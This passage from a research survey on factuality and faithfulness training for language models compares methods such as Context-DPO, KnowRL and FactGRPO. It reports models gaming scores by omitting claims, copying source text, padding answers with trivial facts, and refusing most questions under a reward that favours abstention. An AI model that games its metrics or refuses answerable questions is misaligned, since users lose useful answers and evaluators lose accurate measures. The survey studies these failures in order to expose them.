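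Bi and colleagues reply that their training leaves factual knowledge intact. Context-DPO changed their models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by between −2.2 and +0.7 points. Zhang, Shi and colleagues also found changes of no more than about two points on that test. After KnowPO training, only 4 to 5 percent of the models' answers without documents matched the planted ones. These results show that the models still have most of their knowledge when no document is present, but the tests did not measure whether a model uses that knowledge when a document is false.

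The comparison by Si, Zhao and colleagues gives some evidence about how accurate models are when working with documents. All scores in the table are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Test | Released | Fine-tuned | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered passages (ConFiQA) | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| True passages (FiQA, the factual version of ConFiQA) | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| Retrieved documents (FollowRAG) | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 |
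| FaithEval | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 |

Context-DPO raised accuracy on altered passages by 14.7 points but left it almost unchanged on true ones. The model may have learned partly to avoid the answer it remembered, because that answer was the rejected one in every training pair. This habit would help only when the passage contradicts the model's memory, whereas we would expect more careful reading to help somewhat with both kinds of passage. The comparison cannot confirm this explanation, but it is a reason to include true passages in training.

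Accuracy with retrieved documents also fell slightly. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested the method extensively in ordinary retrieval.

FaithEval is a benchmark of 4,900 examples with counterfactual, inconsistent or unanswerable contexts. Si, Zhao and colleagues use it as a multiple-choice test in which the correct answer is the one in the passage. The drop from 52.0 to 37.5 therefore means that the model followed its passages less often, which is surprising because it had been trained to follow them. The drop doesn't show that the model had learned to reject false passages, because it could have picked wrong options for other reasons. The fine-tuned model also lost 9 points, so the most likely cause is that training on one question format made the models worse at another.

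One way to reduce this drawback is to mix different kinds of context, as most of the later methods do. Longpre and colleagues' gains on true passages suggest that this can work. But KnowPO's irrelevant documents don't answer the question, and CANOE's mixed passages mostly train the model to ignore distractions. When a false document does answer the question, both methods still train the model to repeat it.

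A model could instead learn which source to trust. Suppose the Harwick council's minutes name Dana Reeve as the councillor who proposed closing the pool, and an anonymous post names Owen Pike. A training pair could have Reeve as the preferred answer and Pike as the rejected one, although both names appear in the documents. Other pairs would have to swap the names between the documents, so that the model learns to rely on the source rather than the name. None of the methods described here includes such pairs. CTRL-RAG's combined reward is zero for a wrong answer, but its training documents normally support the right one, so the model gets little practice rejecting false evidence. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize a correct answer that contradicts a faulty document, and leave the problem to future work.

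A system could also decline to answer when the model's confidence is low. On familiar questions, T5 was more confident with the original passage than with the altered one in about 74 percent of cases, but the altered passage did not lower its confidence in the rest. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* proposes recalibrating models so that they abstain when the evidence conflicts. Longpre and colleagues object that abstaining replaces wrong answers with no answers and does not stop the model from ignoring the passage.

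Reporting the conflict would be the most helpful response for many users, for example "The article names Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany." Zhang, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to do something similar, giving both the answer in the passage and the one it had memorized. Its memorization ratio was therefore high, at 76 percent with one prompt, even though 77 percent of its responses included the substituted answer. Their reward would penalize such a response and ConFiQA would not count it as faithful, so training and testing this way encourages models to leave out memorized answers that conflict with the passage.

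### From short answers to long ones

An altered passage tests one fact, usually a name or a date. In a long answer, many errors are unsupported additions, such as an invented reason for a pool's closure. A model can learn to follow a passage that replaces Germany with Taiwan and still make such additions, because they need not contradict the passage.

In early experiments with CANOE, Si, Zhao and colleagues rewarded only correct short answers, which did not make long answers more faithful. The models tended to copy phrases from the passage and lost their ability to write at length. The researchers' tests of Llama 3 also show how little the effect of Context-DPO carried over. The table gives automatic faithfulness scores out of 100.

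| Task | Released | Fine-tuned | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 |
| Simplified text (WikiLarge) | 77.1 | 74.2 | 78.2 |
| Long answers from passages (CLAPNQ) | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 |

Context-DPO's gains of 0.6 to 1.1 points are tiny next to its gain of 14.7 points on ConFiQA. Fine-tuning lowered all three scores.

CANOE's separate reward for long answers was meant to solve this, but it does not check every claim. Suppose the question is who proposed closing the Harwick pool, and the model writes, "Councillor Dana Reeve proposed closing the pool after a fall in visitors." A reader who saw only that sentence could answer "Dana Reeve", so the long answer would earn the reward even though the model invented the fall in visitors. The reward only checks that the long answer contains the right name in a usable form, so any improvement in the rest is a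 side effect.

CTRL-RAG's reward covers the whole answer but penalizes invented details only weakly. Suppose the nine-token Harwick answer, which has a reward of 4, gains seven tokens about visitors that are equally likely with and without the passage. E stays at 12 while √T rises from 3 to 4, so the reward falls to 3. A true detail of the same length would lower the reward by the same amount if the model could have guessed it without the passage. Because the reward measures how much the answer as a whole depends on the documents, a few well-supported tokens can compensate for an unsupported claim.

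## Do models score better by saying less or copying more?

Models can raise their scores in both ways. Factual precision rises when an answer leaves out its least certain claims, and most faithfulness scores rise when a summary repeats the source's wording. Neither change requires the model to learn new facts. Some trained models do state more correct facts and fewer false ones, but a precision score alone cannot distinguish them from models that only say less or copy more.

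### How a score rises without new knowledge

Suppose a model can make ten claims about the history of the Harwick pool. Four have a 95 percent chance of being right, three a 70 percent chance and three a 40 percent chance.

| What the answer includes | Claims | Correct, on average | Wrong, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 71% |
| All but the three least certain claims | 7 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 84% |
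| Only the four most certain claims | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 95% |

The model's knowledge is the same in the first and last rows. Dropping the three least certain claims removes 1.8 wrong claims and 1.2 correct ones, which many readers would welcome. Dropping the next three removes only 0.9 wrong claims and 2.1 correct ones.

Copying more can also raise a model's score without making it better at rewording. Suppose a summarizer includes five facts in each summary, garbles one in ten of the facts it rewords, and never garbles a fact it copies. About 59 percent of its summaries will be free of errors if it rewords all five facts (0.9⁵), compared with 81 percent if it copies three and rewords two (0.9²).

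### Summarizers at equal levels of copying

*FEQA* (2020) notes that summarizers that copy sentences are largely faithful, and that errors become more frequent as the wording differs more from the source. A method meant to improve faithfulness could therefore work just by making the model copy more.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing summarizers that copied the same amount. They measured copying mainly by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the article. They sorted training examples into four groups by the coverage of their reference summaries. As controls, they fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group without trying to improve faithfulness.

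Three people then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news story, the control that copied least had 50.3 percent coverage and 71.8 percent faithfulness. The control that copied most had 86.9 percent coverage and 89.2 percent faithfulness.

Ladhak and colleagues tested two published methods against these controls. The first, loss truncation, drops training examples on which the model has a high loss. The second, Goyal and Durrett's method described earlier, leaves words that a detector flags as unsupported out of the loss. The last column of the table is an estimate from a straight line between the two nearest controls.

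| System (Gigaword) | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all examples | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Unsupported words left out of the loss | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

Both methods made BART 3 to 4 points more faithful, but neither beat a control that copied as much. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying. Copying may explain less than that, since on the line between the controls, loss truncation's extra copying corresponds to only about 0.6 of the 3.8 points it gained. Still, the test shows that choosing training examples with more copying would have worked at least as well. On how-to articles from Wikihow, Goyal and Durrett's method did beat the controls, but loss truncation again did not.

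The selector in the last row is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes one summary from each control, keeps those that a classifier trained on the human judgements labels faithful, and picks the one that copies least. Its summaries were slightly more faithful than ordinary BART's and copied much less. When the selector used the human judgements directly instead of the classifier, faithfulness reached 98 percent at a coverage of 63.6, so at least one control usually produced a faithful summary without copying heavily.

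Neither published method trains on negative examples, so we cannot tell from this test whether the gains Cao and Wang's judges saw from contrastive training would remain if the models being compared copied the same amount from the source.

### Scores that filler can raise

The automatic metrics have the same weakness. In Ladhak and colleagues' tests, an entailment model, FactCC, and Goyal and Durrett's detector all tended to give higher scores to models that copied more.

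Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, raised scores without improving the summaries. When they appended a random sentence from the source to summaries that contained errors, most metrics' scores rose at least as much as when they corrected the errors. They also appended phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", which raised scores on four metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, which they chose because the effect was large, adding a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document raised the AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76.

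A summarizer is unlikely to learn to add that sentence in training, but it could easily learn to add copied ones. This matters for the results on large models because many of them rely on AlignScore. The appended sentences did not raise scores on QuestEval, Cao and Wang's main metric, but those scores also did not meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors.

GPT-4o-mini, prompted directly for a score, was the most reliable of the six metrics, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source document. When Ramprasad and Wallace used source documents that contradicted real-world facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent when the documents were accurate.

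A different kind of filler raises claim-based scores for long answers. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write biographies full of trivial facts, for example that a footballer plays football and belongs to a squad. They trained another copy to repeat easy facts in different words. Both copies scored far above the original model on FActScore.

Their remedy, also called CORE, filters the claims before checking them. It gives each claim *c* a weight:

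> w(c) = min over h of −log p(c | h)

Here *h* is any statement that is true of almost everyone in the test, such as "Dana Reeve is a person", and a trained model estimates the probability *p*. If "Dana Reeve exists" has a probability of 0.99 given *h*, its weight is 0.01. If "Dana Reeve proposed closing the Harwick pool" has a probability of 0.001, its weight is 6.9. CORE then considers only sets of claims in which no claim follows from another, and keeps the set with the highest total weight.

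| Mistral's biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |

Jiang and colleagues trained these models to cheat, so the table shows how wrong a score can be, but not how much ordinary factuality training distorts it.

### When the chosen answer is shorter

Preference training can unintentionally push a model towards short answers. If two answers share eight true claims and one adds two false ones, the more precise answer is also shorter. Over thousands of such pairs, a model can lower its loss by learning to stop early.

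Chen and colleagues, who developed the online rewards for factual reasoning described earlier, found that DPO did exploit this difference and produced much shorter answers. To prevent this, they sampled ten answers to each prompt and chose the pair with the largest gap in factual precision, provided that the gap exceeded 10 percentage points and the chosen answer's length was within 10 percent of the rejected one's. About 3,700 of the 4,000 prompts yielded a suitable pair.

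With matched lengths, the model did not lose detail. DPO started from a fine-tuned model that averaged 17.5 supported claims per answer, and raised this to slightly above the untrained model's level. But the model still had the low win rate reported earlier.

Online training can also favor short answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models often learned to avoid errors by giving overly short or uninformative answers. The researchers added a reward for answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims hardly rose. They suspect the original answers contained so many errors that the judge still preferred the short, accurate ones.

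A shorter answer can still be a real improvement. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), reinforcement learning cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the lost claims were wrong. Mask-DPO, by contrast, raised precision on biographies but cut the number of correct facts by more than a quarter.

Researchers can compare such methods fairly by counting facts at equal precision, much as Ladhak and colleagues compared faithfulness at equal copying. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) makes this comparison for a model trained to meet a requested level of accuracy. Its training examples omit only as many low-confidence details as each level requires. At about 90 percent precision, the model's answers contained more facts than a baseline's.

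### Five methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues describe their study as the first independent reproduction of five factuality-training methods. They tested each method in its original setup and then on a common benchmark. Three were discussed earlier: FLAME, FactAlign and Chen and colleagues' online method, which they call FactGRPO. The other two, FAITH and KnowRL, are for short questions. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt and rewards the model accordingly. KnowRL rewards correct answers and refusals, and also checks facts in the model's reasoning.

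KnowRL's reward shows how training can encourage a model to refuse questions. A correct answer scores 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is below two-thirds.

No method fully reproduced its published results in its original setup:

- **FLAME:** The 70-billion-parameter version beat ordinary DPO by 2.6 points of factual precision on biographies, compared with a published 5.6. Its win rate for helpfulness was 37.7 percent instead of 51.2, although Amatya and colleagues had to replace unreleased reward models and a retired judge.
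- **FactAlign:** The developers' released model did improve on its base model. Supported claims per answer rose from 30.5 to 32.4, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. A smaller model that Amatya and colleagues trained themselves, without the general-purpose data in the original recipe, got worse.
- **KnowRL:** The released model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent. But this measure ignores refusals, which rose from 10 to 93 percent. Out of 500 questions, the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.
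- **FactGRPO:** After about a tenth of the published training, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual prompts. The published gains were about 20 points. The number of supported claims fell on both.
- **FAITH:** Reinforcement learning raised precision by 0.33 points on average, against 1.20 in the closest published comparison.

FactAlign's released model is the clearest exception to the pattern of saying less. It made almost as many claims as before, and more of them were right.

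For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues applied every method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used four datasets. Biographies and Alpaca-Fact require long answers, which the researchers scored with VeriScore using web searches. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA have short answers, which GPT-4o graded. The table gives the results for biographies. F1 combines precision and recall, and recall here reaches its maximum at 20 supported claims.

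| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

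FAITH has the highest precision because it says very little. Its fine-tuning stage uses short reference answers, after which the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. On Alpaca-Fact, the same brevity gave it the lowest precision, 10.1 percent, because an answer with no claims counts as zero. Excluding those answers would raise the figure to 78.1 percent.

After relevance filtering, only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant: FAITH's precision and FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain in F1 on biographies. The F1 gain stopped being significant when the recall target rose from 20 claims to 23. Most of that gain seems to come from fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning added nothing measurable to the long-answer scores.

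The results for 1,000 SimpleQA questions show why refusals need their own column.

| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 812 | 34 | 154 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 851 | 32 | 117 | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 414 | 52 | 534 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 0 | 49 | 951 | 4.9% |

FLAME was more accurate on the questions it answered because it declined more often, which removed 37 wrong answers and two correct ones. That may be a good trade for users. FactGRPO answered more often, adding 18 correct answers and 380 wrong ones.

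FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL stayed within two points of the untrained model's 41.6 percent accuracy on TruthfulQA. FactGRPO fell to 23.1 percent and FAITH to 17.0 percent.

### True claims that do not answer the question

FactGRPO's reward gives full credit to a supported claim about the wrong subject. In one run, Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model switched to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

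These examples come from a run that left out the reward's relevance term. Adding the term made no measurable difference, probably because it contributes at most 0.1 points and training was short. The reward still rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

The reward allows filler, but it is less clear that the training made the model go off topic more often. Across the methods that wrote long answers, 36 to 46 percent of biographies contained irrelevant but supported claims, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range.

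Relevance filtering lowered precision by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, where the prompts are more varied, compared with 4 to 7 points on biographies.

### The scoring mattered more than the training

Amatya and colleagues then checked the biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO, which had scored slightly below the untrained model, now scored above it.

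Changing the judge also changed the results. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, graded as many as a third of the TruthfulQA answers differently and put the untrained model's accuracy at 46.6 percent. That 5-point shift is larger than any difference between the untrained model and FLAME, FactAlign or KnowRL. FactGRPO and FAITH showed large losses under both judges.

When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted the same claims both times for fewer than half of the answers.

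To check VeriScore's labels, two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims. They agreed on whether a claim was supported 78 percent of the time, so some claims are hard for people to judge too. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84 percent of the time. They upheld 97 percent of its acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections, so it probably understates precision.

The relevance filter erred in the same direction. The researchers agreed with 99 percent of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55 percent of its decisions to remove one, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits. They balanced the sample across the automatic labels, so these rates do not describe the whole set of claims.

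### What the reproduction leaves open

Amatya and colleagues worked with much less computing power than most of the original teams. On the common benchmark, they trained small adapters, which are weights added to a frozen model. They trained each method once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. FactGRPO had 400 training steps instead of about 3,700. FLAME's fine-tuning used answers from Llama 2 70B, although the method is meant to use the model's own answers.

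The study therefore shows that the published gains are hard to reproduce on a modest budget, but it does not show that these methods fail at full scale. The result for FactAlign's released model is evidence that at least one can work. None of the five methods is built on injected errors, and none of the four benchmark datasets gives the model a document to summarize, so we cannot learn from these results whether injected errors help or whether factuality training makes summaries more faithful.

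### What a report of gains should include

Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts, abstention rates and scores that take relevance into account. Given Ladhak and colleagues' results, evaluations of summaries and document-based answers also need to report how much text the model copies from the source.

- **Claim counts:** the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer, and how many answers contain no claims. These figures separate FactAlign's released model from one that only drops its least certain statements.
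- **Abstention:** the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers out of all the questions, because accuracy on attempted questions can rise while correct answers disappear.
- **Copying:** coverage and the average length of copied passages, with the faithfulness of an ordinary summarizer that copies equally.
- **Relevance:** the share of supported claims that answer the prompt, not counting repeated or trivial ones, with a human check of the claims that the filter removes.

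The same claim extractor, evidence and judge should score the trained model and its baseline, preferably more than once.

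## Do the gains show grounding or detection of the edit?

Training on false summaries can make a model more grounded in the passage, or it can teach the model to recognize the edits used to create those summaries. In either case, the model should rank correct summaries above false ones made by the same method. The two explanations predict different results when the passage changes or when an edit leaves the summary true.

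### Changing the passage under the same sentences

The most direct test uses two passages and two sentences. In the original Harwick passage, Dana Reeve proposed closing the pool and Owen Pike voted against it. The altered passage swaps their roles. The sentences are "Councillor Dana Reeve proposed closing the pool" and "Councillor Owen Pike proposed closing the pool", so each is true under one passage and false under the other.

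The log-probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. Training used only the original passage, with the Reeve sentence as chosen and the Pike sentence as rejected.

| Model | Passage | Reeve sentence | Pike sentence | Preference for Reeve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Original | −14 | −16 | +2 |
| Before training | Altered | −16 | −14 | −2 |
| After learning to use the passage | Original | −13 | −19 | +6 |
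| After learning to use the passage | Altered | −19 | −13 | −6 |
| After learning to detect the edit | Original | −13 | −19 | +6 |
| After learning to detect the edit | Altered | −15 | −17 | +2 |

With the original passage, the preference for Reeve has grown from 2 to 6 in both trained models, so the DPO margin is 4. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. With the altered passage, the grounded model reverses its preference, but the edit detector still prefers Reeve.

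A model's lean is how much it favors the Reeve sentence regardless of the passage, measured as the average of its two preferences. The effect of the passage is half the difference between those preferences.

| Model | Lean | Effect of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2 |
| After learning to use the passage | 0 | 6 |
| After learning to detect the edit | 4 | 2 |

A real model would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, so it is important to run the test before training as well as after. Suppose a good summarizer starts with a passage effect of 5 and no lean, and training adds only a lean of 4. Its preferences would go from +5 and −5 to +9 and −1. They would still reverse, but training would not have made the model more grounded.

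The altered passage should keep Reeve first and change who did what. If the researcher only swaps the two names, Pike comes first, and a model that always credits the first person mentioned will pass the test. The altered passage should also use the same words as the original as far as possible, so that a model cannot pass by checking which words appear.

The prediction is different when the negative adds a detail. If it adds "a fall in visitors", the altered passage can report that visitor numbers had fallen. Both sentences are then true, so a grounded model should lose most of its preference for the shorter sentence but need not prefer the longer one.

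A model should pass an item only if it prefers the right sentence for each passage. A model that always prefers the original sentence is right in half of all comparisons but passes none of the items, while a model that guesses passes about a quarter of items. Researchers should also have the model write its own summary of each altered passage, because ranking two finished sentences differs from writing one.

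### Four other tests

The remaining tests are easier to run on existing data, but their results are harder to interpret.

| Test | If the model became more grounded | If it learned to detect the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage | It ranks the sentences at about chance. | It still prefers the unedited sentence. |
| Edit a correct sentence but keep it true | It accepts the edited sentence. | It disfavors the edited sentence. |
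| Use kinds of error that were not in training | Some of the gain remains. | Most of the gain disappears. |
| Use errors that models made unprompted | Some of the gain remains. | Most of the gain disappears, unless the errors share the trace. |

Removing the passage has a well-known precedent in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) found that a classifier could often guess the right label from the statement alone, because the people who wrote the statements had left clues, such as negation in those that contradicted the text. FactCC's negation rule could leave the same clue, since it turns "was predicted" into "wasn't predicted".

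A researcher can run this check before any preference training by giving a separate classifier the chosen and rejected summaries without their articles. If the classifier separates them well, the pairs contain traces of the edit that the summarizer could learn too. The articles should cover invented or very recent events, since a model could otherwise pick the correct summary using facts from its training data. Accuracy at chance would not rule out every shortcut. For example, a model could learn to reject any sentence containing a word absent from the article, without working out what the article means.

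The language model that writes the errors can also make the true edits for the test by rewording correct sentences without changing their facts. If the trained summarizer disfavors "Councillor Reeve put forward the closure of the pool" as strongly as it disfavors a false version, it is probably responding to the rewording.

Tests on new kinds of error give less clear results. A model trained on swapped names may have learned to check names against the passage but still accept "Repairing the pool cost £400,000" when the passage gives that figure only as an estimate. It would then fail on dropped qualifiers because its grounding is narrow, not because it relies on traces of the edit.

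Success on errors that models made unprompted doesn't clearly show grounding either. In the evaluation of contrastive training, human judges counted errors in summaries the models wrote themselves, so the improvement was not limited to recognizing edited text. But a summarizer can make fewer errors by avoiding risky kinds of sentences, saying less, or copying more from the passage, even if it doesn't check its sentences against the passage any more closely.

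### Evidence from detectors

Most published tests on real errors concern detectors. *PARALLAX* compared 22 ways of detecting hallucinations, most of which read a model's internal states. The 0.98 that word similarity reaches on HaluEval, mentioned earlier, comes from a formula that produces one number for each pair of false and reference answers, not from a classifier with the source hidden. The paper gives no rule for turning that number into a score for a single answer.

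One possible rule would score each answer by its similarity to the reference. The reference would then score 1 by definition, and almost any other answer would score lower, however carefully written. The 0.98 therefore suggests that the two sets of answers differ in wording, but it does not measure how well a model could identify a false answer by its style.

The study's results for DRIFT, a classifier that uses changes in internal states between layers, are more informative. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself to HaluEval prompts. The drop may be partly because a model's own errors are harder to detect, but it shows how much a score can depend on where the false answers came from.

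One of the 22 methods learns from injected errors by comparing the internal states for a response with those for a corrupted copy, which has swapped entities, changed numbers, flipped negations or what the paper calls "boundary violations". It scored 0.571, compared with 0.5 for guessing, on RAGTruth, where people labelled errors that models had made without being asked to.

The study reports that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and none was significantly better than chance. The method that learned from corruptions was at the top of that range, while two classifiers trained on labelled real errors scored about 0.47. The failure is therefore not specific to training on corruptions, though it looks like that of a detector that learned the corruptions and little else. In Huang and Lane's tests, described earlier, a detector trained to read RAGTruth's texts did well on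 its summaries, so the errors are detectable, and the problem may lie in reading internal states.

The study's figures also need caution because they are inconsistent. Its tables list one method at 0.78 on RAGTruth and another at 0.39, both outside the stated range. They also give the method trained on corruptions two scores on HaluEval, 0.54 and 0.970. The method failed on real errors whichever score is right. A score of 0.970 would mean it still recognized ready-made errors, as expected if it had learned to detect edits, while 0.54 would mean it failed on those too.

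Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs from HaluCheck, their benchmark of injected errors. Both models improved on HaluCheck's own test set, which shared no passages or facts with the training data. On outside benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of software agents. The researchers suspect that the outside benchmarks contained different types of error and more complex contexts. We would expect this result if the models had partly learned how HaluCheck's errors look, though the improvement on Chinese text suggests they also learned something more general.

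Qiu and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, those that did better on HaluCheck tended to be better at detecting natural hallucinations. This supports using injected errors to test models, but it is weaker support for training on them, because a generally capable model tends to detect both kinds of error well without training on either.

### Style as the trace

Lakara and colleagues warn that careless error injection can teach a summarizer the style of the chosen summaries instead of faithfulness. The drop in faithfulness after heavy rewriting, described earlier, fits this explanation, but the model scored just as low when the rejected summaries had only changed names, dates and figures. Those summaries were closest in style to the correct ones, so training on them should have worked best if style were the main problem. The warning is plausible, but these scores do not establish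 it. A more direct check would be to test the trained model on correct summaries reworded by the same language model.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) shows more clearly that DPO can learn style from pairs meant to teach facts. It cites Moya and colleagues' finding that, from the first training step, preference training learns any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected texts. An editor's habits are such a feature if the editor writes only the rejected texts.

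Their experiment used sampled answers instead of injected errors. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on text about facts that had changed over time, such as who held an office. They then built preference pairs, with a reference answer as the chosen text and the model's own answer as the rejected one. But the model had already learned most of the facts, and a judge model rated 85.2 percent of the rejected answers correct, so most pairs differed only in length and wording.

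Ordinary DPO on these pairs lowered accuracy from 88.5 to 73.8 percent. The researchers' alternative reverses the preference in pairs whose rejected answer is correct and gives those pairs a smaller weight. If *p* is the share of rejected answers that are false, the weight is:

> w = p ÷ (1 − p)

Here *p* is 0.148, so *w* is about 0.17. In 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model toward the style of the reference answers with full weight. The other 852 push it away with a weight of 0.17 each, which also adds up to about 148. If the difference in style is about the same in every pair, the two pushes cancel at the start of training and only the difference in facts remains. This method reached 98.2 percent.

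That result comes from a single run, and the same judge model both labelled the pairs and scored the answers. Still, the three methods ranked in the same order with two other base models.

Removing the mislabeled pairs may not be enough, judging by a second experiment on questions about long stories. About a third of the rejected answers were false. When Yamamoto and Kawahara left out pairs whose rejected answer was correct, none of nine settings raised accuracy more than 0.6 points above the 56.2 percent measured before preference training. Their method's best results averaged 58.6 percent over three runs. A method that corrects only for length reached 57.3 percent, so length seems to account for part of the problem.

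Style may not explain the whole gain. Reversing a pair also trains the model to prefer its own correct answer, and the loss has a term that keeps those answers from becoming less likely. Either could help even if the two texts had the same style.

Injected errors have a similar problem when a language model rewrites only the rejected summaries, as in TrueBrief, because the rewriting also changes their style. Rewording the chosen summaries with the same model would remove much of this difference.

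### Tests on trained generators

A limited search found no study that gave a text generator the two-passage test, or hid its source, after preference training with factual errors. The Context-DPO experiments compared altered and true passages, but they used models trained on altered passages. The closest other experiments used models that take images as well as text.

*mDPO* (2024) tested whether DPO needs the evidence during training. One copy of a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,000 preference pairs about images, and another on the same pairs with the images removed. The copy trained without images did about as well or slightly better on a test of hallucinations about images, so DPO seems to have taught the model little that depended on seeing them. However, the pairs reflected general preferences, and closely matched pairs with factual errors might have made the images more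 useful.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, removed a caption instead. They gave the model an image, a question and a caption, and measured how strongly it preferred a correct description to a hallucinated one. They then repeated the measurement without the caption. In the notation used for DPO earlier, their measure is:

> gain = β (margin with the caption − margin without it)

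The gains for DPO and two of its variants clustered near zero. Ko and colleagues conclude that preference training leaves models insensitive to context. But both conditions included the image, and a caption largely repeats what the image shows. A model that relied entirely on the image could also have a gain near zero, so the result does not show that these models ignore evidence in general.

They then added a loss term that falls as the gain rises, so training directly rewards a preference that depends on the caption. This lowered the rate of hallucinated responses a little further. Their text-only experiment does not test grounding, because it removes the user's question instead of a source and measures general answer quality.

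*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads text and images, on 1,834 pairs from NQ-SWAP, a dataset of questions with altered passages, and then tested it on text and images that supported different answers. Before training, the model strongly favored whichever came second. After training, it followed misleading images less often overall. But its preference for text when the text came second grew stronger, and its preference for images when the image came second fell only slightly. In the terms of the two-passage test, training seems to have added a lean toward text more than an ability to weigh the evidence.

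### When detection still helps

Learning to detect the edits can reduce real errors if the model's own errors have the same surface features as the edits. Suppose the rejected summaries often end with a comment such as "reflecting wider pressure on the town's budget". A summarizer can learn to avoid such endings without checking them against the passage. If it used to add unsupported comments of this kind, its summaries will now contain fewer errors.

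As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 of its 1,000 summaries ended with a comment about causes, and the articles supported 50 of those comments. Avoiding all such comments would remove 150 errors and 50 true statements, which many users would accept. In a collection of articles that usually explain why things happened, the articles might support 150 of the 200, so avoiding them all would remove only 50 errors but 150 true statements. A grounded summarizer would drop only the unsupported comments in both collections.

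Learning to detect the traces left by name swaps is less likely to help. If a program fills gaps with common names like "John Smith", a model may learn to treat such names as signs of an error. It could still wrongly credit Owen Pike, whose name appears in the passage.

Ko and colleagues found that errors can fall sharply even when their measure of context use stays near zero. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's responses that contained a hallucination on two image-description tests.

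| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| DPO with captions (C-DPO) | 5.9 | 14.9 |
| Ko and colleagues' method | 4.8 | 13.8 |

The gain from the caption stayed near or below zero throughout C-DPO training, yet the model hallucinated far less often. The added term for context use improved each test result by only about one more percentage point. We cannot tell from this whether C-DPO taught the model to use the image better or to avoid objects it often invents. Either would help someone who wants accurate descriptions.

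If a summarizer will always work on the same kind of document, making fewer real errors may be reason enough to use it, whatever the mechanism, as long as it doesn't omit too much. Grounding matters more for a system that answers from retrieved documents, because the evidence changes with every question and may contradict what the model has learned.

### When the model has only its memory

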